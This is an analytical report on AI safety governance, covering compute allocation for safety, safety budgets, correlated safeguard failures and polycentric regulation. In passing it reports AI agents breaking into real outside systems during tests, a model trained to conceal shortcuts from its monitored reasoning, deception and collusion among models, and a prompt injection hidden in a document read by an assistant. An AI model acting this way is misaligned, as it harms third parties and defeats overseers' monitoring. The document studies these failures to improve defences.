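A frontier company faces a version of this problem when it divides its chips between developing more capable models, making models safer and serving customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how a regulator should divide those chips during the period when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. All three uses have diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research slows that research by only 29% and, because compute keeps growing, delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Doubling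 the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by about a fifth.

Gan describes the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI if that has not happened yet. Half of the total hazard comes from time spent with dangerous models and half from each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later hazard by the same proportion. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, then:

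chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Gan sets this chance at 75% at full speed. That figure and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), where they are given only "for the sake of example". In the same example, careful regulation cuts the risk to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The results therefore depend heavily on numbers that nobody measured.

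The regulator in the model may cost customers no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and may delay no capability by more than a year. If it takes the extra safety compute only from customers, the results are:

| How the company divides its compute | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
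| Safety gets more than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51% | 14% |

The cumulative hazard drops by nearly half both when the risk falls from 75% to 51% and when it falls from 25% to 14%. Gan gets the second column by scaling down the hazard in the first, so the second column is not separate evidence that the policy works.

Spending early lowers the risk by nearly 7 points compared with spending a constant share, without customers losing more overall. Knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the period, and customers lose less at the start because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

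This advice appears to conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down matters most late in the period, when risk is higher and smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive by the end for the company to raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' over time, and even that might not be enough. If AI agents make alignment researchers ten times as productive, it could be right to save more of the compute for later.

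### Who should give up the compute

The regulator could instead take safety compute from capability research, which would also give safety researchers more time before each new capability arrived. Gan finds that, starting from the constant 14.8% share, moving a little more compute into safety removes 25% more hazard if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that researchers will no longer need once the period ends. If customers could then use all of those chips, their share of the compute would jump to 95%, so they would lose a lot by waiting. Taking compute from research would then lose them 68% more in services than taking it from them directly, which is too much for a 25% gain in safety. If customers could never use more than 45% of the compute, taking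 it from research would lose them 6% less, so it should come from research. The two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5% of the compute at the end.

Research should be worthwhile more often as the regulator asks for more safety, because losing a unit of compute hurts customers more when they have less left. Once the regulator is willing to reduce customers' services by about 30%, research becomes the better source of additional safety compute, even if customers could use every chip that research would release.

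The answer also changes if research starts with more than 64% of the compute, because taking one percentage point from a larger share slows research less. Anthropic may be past this level. According to its accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

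The choice matters less than the amount when the regulator asks for little. With the 11.5% limit on customers' losses, allowing the regulator to cut research as well lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 percentage points. With a limit of 69%, allowing this lowers the risk from 30% to 21%, even when customers could use all the released chips.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much larger shift, giving at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to safety, which would leave 5% for capability research. By Gan's formula for the pace of research, that would delay the end of the period by about 15 months, three months more than the regulator in the model allows. The project wants a long delay, so it would not see this as a flaw.

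Either rule would be hard to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all the work they do with their safety compute, so a company that secretly used it for capability research would have to share most of the results with its rivals. The project would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. Governments have not yet set such a minimum. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, does not reserve any compute for safety.

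Gan's model covers one company and assumes that the danger of losing control ends when the period does, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The model is most useful for showing which facts would change the answer, such as how much compute customers could use, and the 51% should not be read as a forecast.

### Choosing a rule before the facts are known

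A regulator may have to set each intervention's share of resources before anyone knows how well safety research works. One method for such choices is minimax regret. Regret is how much worse the result of a decision is than the best result available to someone who had known the facts. The regulator calculates the largest regret each allocation rule could cause and picks the rule for which it is smallest. This does not require estimating how likely each set of facts is.

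| Illustrative rule | Risk if safety research works well | Risk if it works badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on safety research | 50% | 80% | 10 points |
| Rely on slowing down | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Do some of both | 54% | 73% | 4 points |

The lowest achievable risk is 50% if safety research works well and 70% if it works badly. Combining safety research with slowing down is never the best option, but its risk is never more than 4 percentage points above the lowest, so a planner using minimax regret would choose it. A planner who cared only about the worst outcome would rely on slowing down, because its risk never exceeds 70%.

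Gan applies this method to 13 possible versions of safety research. In some, the research is a quarter as productive as in the main case, and in others its lessons apply less well to stronger models. The regulator must choose constant shares that stay within its limits in every version. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make AI more capable, the chosen rule is at most 0.3 points worse than the best constant rule for that version.

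In the other three versions, safety work also speeds up capability research, and the regret reaches 5.9 points under the 11.5% limit. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator who had known this could have moved more compute into safety without exceeding the limit. Knowing how much safety research advances capability may therefore be more useful for choosing the shares than knowing exactly how productive that research is.

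A rule can have little regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the chosen rule has almost no regret, but the chance of catastrophe is still about 97%, compared with 98% at full speed. Regret is low only because no feasible division of compute would have reduced the risk much. Someone who thinks this case is likely should look for a different kind of measure, such as a halt.

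### How much to spend in total

All of these calculations start from a fixed budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how large that budget should be. Jones begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

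Jones values a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If spending could remove the whole risk, this would justify spending roughly 5% of output a year for 20 years.

Spending probably could not eliminate all of the risk from AI, so Jones builds a model with a limit on how much it can eliminate. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that portion. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive now. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of output.

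Jones then runs the model 10 million times, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the effectiveness of spending from zero to almost complete.

| Result across the simulations | |
|---|---|
| Average best spending | 8.1% of output a year |
| Simulations in which the best spending is at least 1% | 65.1% |
| Simulations in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% |

The best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Under the main assumptions, it buys about $3 worth. If spending were only a fifth as effective, it would buy 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep the money. The same is true if the original risk is 0.1%, because the first dollar then buys about 30 cents' worth.

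These results make a strong case that even people who care nothing about future generations should take a 1% risk of extinction seriously. They are much weaker as a guide to setting a budget. The effectiveness of spending is the most important unknown, and Jones chooses a wide range for it without evidence from real programmes. One percent of American output is nearly $300 billion a year. In the model, people can spend that much well immediately, but a real government would first have to train researchers and build institutions. It would make sense to increase spending in stages and use some of the early money to learn which measures work.

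Jones also considers AI more or less alone, while a government has to guard against nuclear war, natural pandemics and other disasters too. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. For example, a country might reasonably give up 30% of its income to prevent any one of four disasters, but it could not pay to prevent all four. Governments should therefore set the budget for AI alongside the budgets for other catastrophes. When a measure helps against several of them, as faster vaccine production does, governments should count its benefits for each.

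## Checking that safeguards do not fail together

A government that spreads its budget over several safeguards gets much less protection if one mistake can defeat them all.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast this with the older hope of finding one dependable solution to alignment, and note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind now appeal to defence in depth.

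Several weak safeguards can protect better than one strong one if they fail independently. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats them all, the ten together still fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add cost without adding protection.

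### The common-cause formula

Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors that share one connection to a pipe. Each sensor can break down separately, but if solids plug the connection, both miss a dangerous rise in pressure.

Reliability engineers describe such cases with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting all the safeguards at once. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *q*, then:

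chance that all fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that every safeguard fails for its own reasons. For three safeguards with *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.01 and the separate failures contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The chance that all three fail is therefore about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently.

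| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards all fail | Ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

β is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. Once it reaches 10%, going from three safeguards to ten hardly helps. Keeping three and reducing β to 1% helps much more. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a safety system for generative AI, proves that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the shared cause. The effect is even larger for very reliable parts. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes on data centres, gives an example with ten components that each fail 1% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰ if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if β is 1%.

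The formula simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every safeguard at once, but damp air in a factory might ruin some gas detectors months before others, which gives staff time to notice. Rausand also points out that the formula holds the total failure rate fixed, so reducing the common causes appears to make separate failures more frequent, though a real improvement need not have that effect.

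### Why β may be high for AI

For industrial safety equipment, the international standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. The answers give values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that decide when to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the parts that carry out the action. There is little reason to expect β to be as low for AI safeguards, because most are software and many are AI models.

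Having separate teams write software does not make its failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem.

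AI models appear to have the same problem. The paper also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and taking a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Other research the paper cites found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others favours those that resemble it. A company that uses one AI model to check another may therefore get less protection as both improve.

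Safeguards can also share a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni et al., 2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters. If the filter on users' requests can't interpret it, the filter on the model's answers probably can't either.

An attack can bypass some safeguards entirely. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented failure rates for an insurance company's AI assistant. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model alone lets 40% of attacks through, and filters on the request and the answer reduce that to 6%. When an attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant later reads, the model alone lets 80% through. The request filter barely helps because it never inspects that document, and 42% of attacks succeed even with both filters. Adding a second model that has no power to act, and that reads the document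 and passes on only a summary, reduces this to 4.2%. A planner should therefore count how many safeguards can stop a particular attack, which may be far fewer than the number installed.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai applied this reasoning to alignment. They took seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the model so much, that developers will not use it.
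- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Deception:** early in training, a model learns to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people relying on one to check another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations.
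- **Hard checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Unsafe generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The table gives the verdicts from the paper's own table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, unsafe generalisation |
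| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, unsafe generalisation |
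| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost, with capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined result | Cost, unsafe generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to adopt, and they share five weaknesses. All three adjust a model's behaviour after the usual pretraining, and all depend on a person or model being able to recognise a good answer. If these verdicts are right, using all three would protect a company against no more of the seven conditions than using human feedback alone.

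Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering complement each other best. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss. Collusion, emergent misalignment, difficulty in checking and capability jumps could each make debate fail, but representation engineering should still work in those cases. Both remain vulnerable to unsafe generalisation. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice, and when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with it.

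Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness, so in theory they complement each other even better. But if Scientist AI is too expensive for companies to use, only representation engineering would be in place. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be more willing to pay for Scientist AI, since they have less to lose by falling behind commercial rivals.

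The paper's table and text differ on some of these verdicts. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as potentially prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and the case for giving it priority is much weaker. The text also lists capability jumps as a definite weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

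Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call their conclusions exploratory. They did not test the techniques together or estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and other safeguards that do not rely on training a model well, which may add more protection because they work differently. The paper supports the claim that the three cheap techniques are poor substitutes for one another more strongly than the claim that any particular pair would be safe.

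### Shared weaknesses in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that separate companies can have the same weakness. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three other developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) covers Google's disclosure.

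Anthropic's incidents show how one error can weaken two safeguards. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The mistake ended the test's isolation from the internet and made what the models had been told false, so they had less reason to hold back when their restraint was the main protection left. The mistake does not fully explain their behaviour, because Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

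A regulator should not treat the four companies' precautions as independent of one another. The companies train their models in similar ways and give them similar hacking tests, so a mistaken belief about how models behave in those tests could affect all four. This is true even though the companies may have had different technical faults, and some may have found incidents only because OpenAI's prompted them to look.

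A safeguard can also damage another one directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an example. During one training run, developers penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the penalty had worked.

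People who monitor AI systems often read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The penalty taught the model to leave out the evidence they needed, so it weakened monitoring while appearing to reduce the problem. Google therefore does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering might similarly train a model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest. The common-cause formula does not cover such cases because it treats each safeguard's failure rate as fixed, whereas adding one safeguard may raise the failure rate of another.

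### Can safeguards make a catastrophe worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safeguards may do harm even when they work as intended. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

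They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not object to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not make the next scalpel more dangerous.

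Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. This is their reply to an optimist who would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Even if AI strengthened defences and threats equally, it could be disastrous for the threats to get ahead briefly.

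Another response is to accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage when they happen. Handholds on a cliff, for example, make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. Restricting what an AI system can access may also do both, because it leaves the system fewer ways to cause harm and limits how far the harm can spread.

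The third kind of reply concerns what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. People might also learn from a failure how to prevent the next one, or gain enough from AI to outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, and consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. They agree that cases like the village are complicated.

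The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that failure is certain. Suppose AI without a safeguard is certain to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, while AI with the safeguard has a 10% chance of causing a larger one later. On average, the safeguard saves lives if the later disaster would kill fewer than 100,000 people, and leads to more deaths if it would kill more than that. A safeguard therefore helps if it reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

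People can also learn from failures much smaller than those in the argument, as OpenAI did in 2026. But if a company then uses its improved security to justify training a much stronger model, some of the original concern applies again.

Another option is to halt the development of more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible responses, and neither helps AI become more powerful before it fails. Their argument therefore counts against safeguards that companies use as permission to build more powerful systems, and it gives some support to a halt.

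Wrongly assuming that safeguards are independent makes this danger worse. A company that multiplies three failure rates of 10% will conclude that its safeguards fail together 0.1% of the time. It might then release a powerful model that it would have held back if it had known the true figure was 1.1%.

### A procedure for planners

A planner can begin by listing every way a catastrophe could happen and the safeguards meant to stop each one. A safeguard should count only if it could detect or block that route. The planner can then look for anything the safeguards have in common. Rausand's checklist for industrial equipment includes shared designs, software, staff, procedures and locations. For AI, four shared features deserve particular attention.

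| Shared feature | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Two safety tests both assume that the model does not know it is being tested | Limit the model's access to computers and money, which helps even if it knows |
| Supplier | A model and the filter that checks its answers come from the same developer | Use a filter from another developer, or fixed rules that do not rely on AI |
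| People | The team that designed a safeguard also tests it | Hire outside testers with a different background |
| Funder | Every outside auditor depends on contracts from the company it audits | Pay the auditors from a levy on the whole industry |

A different supplier is not enough if both suppliers trained their models on similar data.

Engineers who protect particle accelerators can choose two barriers that respond to different physical signals, use different technologies and draw on different power sources. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) warns that a very reliable barrier may add little protection if its main cause of failure also affects another layer.

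Planners should then test the safeguards together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 out of 100 simulated attacks. If they were independent, about one attack would get past both. If six do, the joint failure rate is about 6%, and planners should find out what those six attacks have in common. They should also measure how well each existing safeguard works before and after the company adds a new one, which would help catch problems like the one in Google's training run. Such tests cannot reveal a weakness that both the testers and the designers overlook, so the true joint failure rate may be higher.

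Planners should favour measures that fail for different reasons, even if some of them are weaker individually. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first one does, the two fail together 5% of the time. If it instead fails 30% of the time but independently of the first, they fail together only 3% of the time, so the less reliable addition is the better choice.

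For example, when someone tries to use an AI model to help make a biological weapon, a jailbreak that gets past one filter may also get past a second. A DNA supplier that checks its customers can still stop that attacker, and stocks of protective equipment can save lives if the supplier is fooled.

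## Dividing the work among many authorities: polycentric governance

An AI developer, a DNA supplier and a health ministry might all have to act to stop an attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon. Nobody commands all three, and most other AI risks also involve actors with no common authority over them. Planners can try to create such an authority or to make the existing authorities work better together. Political scientists call the second arrangement polycentric governance, provided the authorities respond to one another.

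### When many authorities form a system

Many scholars once thought American metropolitan areas had too many small governments with overlapping powers, and wanted to merge them. In 1961 Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that nobody should condemn this arrangement before studying how it worked. They used "polycentric" to mean "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The centres form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account, for example by competing, signing contracts or using an agreed way to settle disputes. Later definitions make the shared framework explicit, as in *Polycentricity*, where Aligica and Tarko require the centres to operate under an overarching set of rules.

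Two neighbouring towns, each with its own fire brigade, illustrate the difference between fragmented and polycentric governance. The service is merely fragmented if neither brigade ever crosses the boundary and their hoses don't fit each other's hydrants. It becomes polycentric if the towns keep separate brigades but agree to help each other with large fires, use the same fittings and let a court decide who pays.

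The 1961 essay also gives tests for how large an authority should be. The most useful one for AI is the "criterion of control", under which an authority's boundaries should contain whatever it is trying to control. Pasadena could not clean up its smog alone because much of the air came from elsewhere in southern California, so responsibility moved first to county districts and then increasingly to the state.

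Other tests can point to an authority of a different size. A small city may not be able to afford its own machine for painting road markings, so sharing one with its neighbours is more efficient. A city that dumps its sewage in a river affects people downstream who have no vote in the city. AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because a company in California can release a model that affects people in every country.

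An authority can also pay someone else to do the work. A town can hire a private company to spray for mosquitoes, but it can hold the company to account only if it can measure the result. A regulator could hire outside testers for AI models, but their work would be harder to judge because there is no common unit for measuring danger.

### Elinor Ostrom's argument about climate change

Vincent Ostrom's wife, Elinor, applied polycentric governance to climate change in 2009, the year she won the Nobel memorial prize in economics. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) begins with the standard theory of collective action. The theory predicts that nobody will cut emissions unless an outside authority makes them, because everyone benefits from other people's cuts whether or not they cut their own.

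Ostrom thought the evidence contradicted that prediction. Many groups that share a forest or fishery do restrain themselves when members can talk to one another, know who has promised what and can see who is keeping the promise. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, forests were in better condition where the group regularly monitored its members. This held regardless of how formally the group was organised or how much it depended on the forest. (The study shows a correlation, and people with a healthy forest may also have more reason to guard it.)

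Some action on climate change also brings local benefits. American metropolitan areas cut fine-particle pollution by about a third in the 1980s and 1990s, which added roughly four months to average life expectancy. Some of the same measures also reduced greenhouse gas emissions. A city has a reason to take such measures even if no other city does.

Small authorities can experiment cheaply and copy what works. Berkeley, in California, offered to pay the up-front cost of solar panels and let owners repay it through their property taxes over 20 years. The loss would have been small if the scheme had failed, but applicants claimed the first $1.5 million within ten minutes, and Colorado passed a law that let its own cities do the same.

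Mistakes in a global scheme can be much more expensive. The Kyoto Protocol let developing countries sell credits for avoided emissions, and credits for destroying one industrial gas, HFC-23, became worth more than the gas. Some manufacturers made more of it to be paid for destroying it. Payments exceeded €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

Trust is easier to build when people can see what others are doing. A utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 customers a statement comparing their energy use with that of their neighbours. Over six months, these customers cut their use by 2% more than those who got ordinary bills. People are less likely to make sacrifices if they suspect that everyone else is cheating, and it is hard to reassure them about strangers on the other side of the world.

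The argument also implies that redundancy is useful. Ten states in the north-eastern and mid-Atlantic United States set up their own market in emission permits, which could continue even if the federal government lost interest. Ostrom saw such efforts as an addition to a global agreement.

### What went wrong with local climate action

Cole (2015) recounts in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* that stalled negotiations led other scholars to take up the approach. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* goes further than Ostrom and lists competition between decision-makers among at least six advantages over central direction by national governments. Competition makes residents better off when cities compete to offer the best bus service, but it can do harm when countries compete to attract polluting factories.

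Ostrom herself described four common problems. Factories can move to places with weaker rules. Companies may not invest in cleaner technology if every region has a different policy. Some governments contribute nothing while others pay. The consultants who certify emission cuts may not be competent. One study of 93 Kyoto projects found that in most of them, the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case.

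The emissions record does not settle the argument. Dozens of countries have cut their emissions, yet the global total is still at a record high. Local policies and global treaties operated at the same time, so it is hard to credit or blame either one.

Critics also argue that talk of many centres can hide unequal power. When developing countries wanted one UN body to deal with intellectual property in trade, rich countries moved the question to a second body and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite developing countries' protests. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use this case in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* to illustrate "forum shopping", or choosing the institution most likely to give the desired answer. The United States led most of the successful examples.

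Dividing authority can blur responsibility too. If 50 bodies each have a small part in preventing a disaster, each can say that another should have acted. Ostrom conceded that something similar can happen with climate change, where governments can use legitimate arguments over who caused the problem as an excuse to do nothing. The solution is to assign each body's duties in advance, which many polycentric arrangements fail to do.

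### Who controls what at the end of 2026

AI governance has many centres of decision. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations and more than 1,400 standards related to AI, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. Most people in the world have had little say in these rules. The UN estimated in 2024 that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about 100 belonged to none. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites this estimate and adds that most international commitments on AI are not binding.

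| Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it | A company that waits loses ground to its rivals |
| US federal government | Restrict chip exports and examine models before release | Companies submit to the examinations voluntarily |
| US states | Pass AI laws and sue companies | Rules differ from state to state |
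| European Union | Set rules for AI sold in its market | Duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China | Regulate its own developers | Its AI rules have largely concerned content, such as deepfakes |
| United Nations | Assess evidence and bring governments together | It cannot order a company to stop |
| Standards bodies | Write common definitions and tests | Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
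| Insurers | Charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them | They could not pay for a civilisational catastrophe |
| Large buyers | Refuse products that fall short of a standard | They may want fewer safeguards |

(The dates for the EU's high-risk rules come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026.)

The table understates how unequal these authorities are. Chesterman notes that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Governments can still exercise power when they choose to. The United States has limited other countries' access to advanced chips, although one administration's controls on exporting model weights lapsed when the next declined to enforce them.

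Buyers can push AI companies toward safety or away from it. Anthropic asked the US defence department not to use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A plan to enforce safety through government contracts therefore depends on whether the government wants safety restrictions in what it buys.

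Congress may soon add another centre of authority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
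| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Leaving stronger state laws in place would provide a backup if the federal regulator were weak. California has already acted separately, suing OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But companies could face conflicting demands, so a law that keeps both levels of regulation should also specify how they share evidence and who decides in an emergency.

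### Is AI governance polycentric?

AI governance has many independent centres, but the definition also requires them to adjust to one another, and they do so only some of the time. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this worked. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. The G7 group of rich democracies turned these into a code of conduct, and the OECD then helped to develop a way for companies to report whether they were following it. Inside the European Union, member states coordinate through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which Decker describes in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* as a polycentric system within the EU's wider one.

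Companies sometimes respond to one another's disclosures as well. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found the break-ins by its models. Anthropic did this voluntarily, as no shared rule required it.

Shared rules are the weakest part. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which comes close to the kind of link a polycentric system needs. But they promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

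AI governance is polycentric in some areas and merely fragmented in others. It works best for technical standards and voluntary reporting. For the most dangerous systems, authorities have few agreed definitions, no common test that a model must pass and no body that can settle a dispute between the United States and China.

### The case for a central body

Cihon and colleagues compared central and dispersed institutions by looking at past treaties. Separate institutions can work against each other, and a central body can prevent this. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged companies to replace older refrigerants with hydrofluorocarbons, which strongly warm the climate, while other agreements were trying to limit warming. By contrast, the WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its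 rules.

A single body can also be cheaper to take part in. Poor countries and charities cannot send experts to dozens of meetings. Separate institutions have to compete for the same few machine learning specialists.

Smaller groups tend to reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the number of countries does not explain all of the delay.

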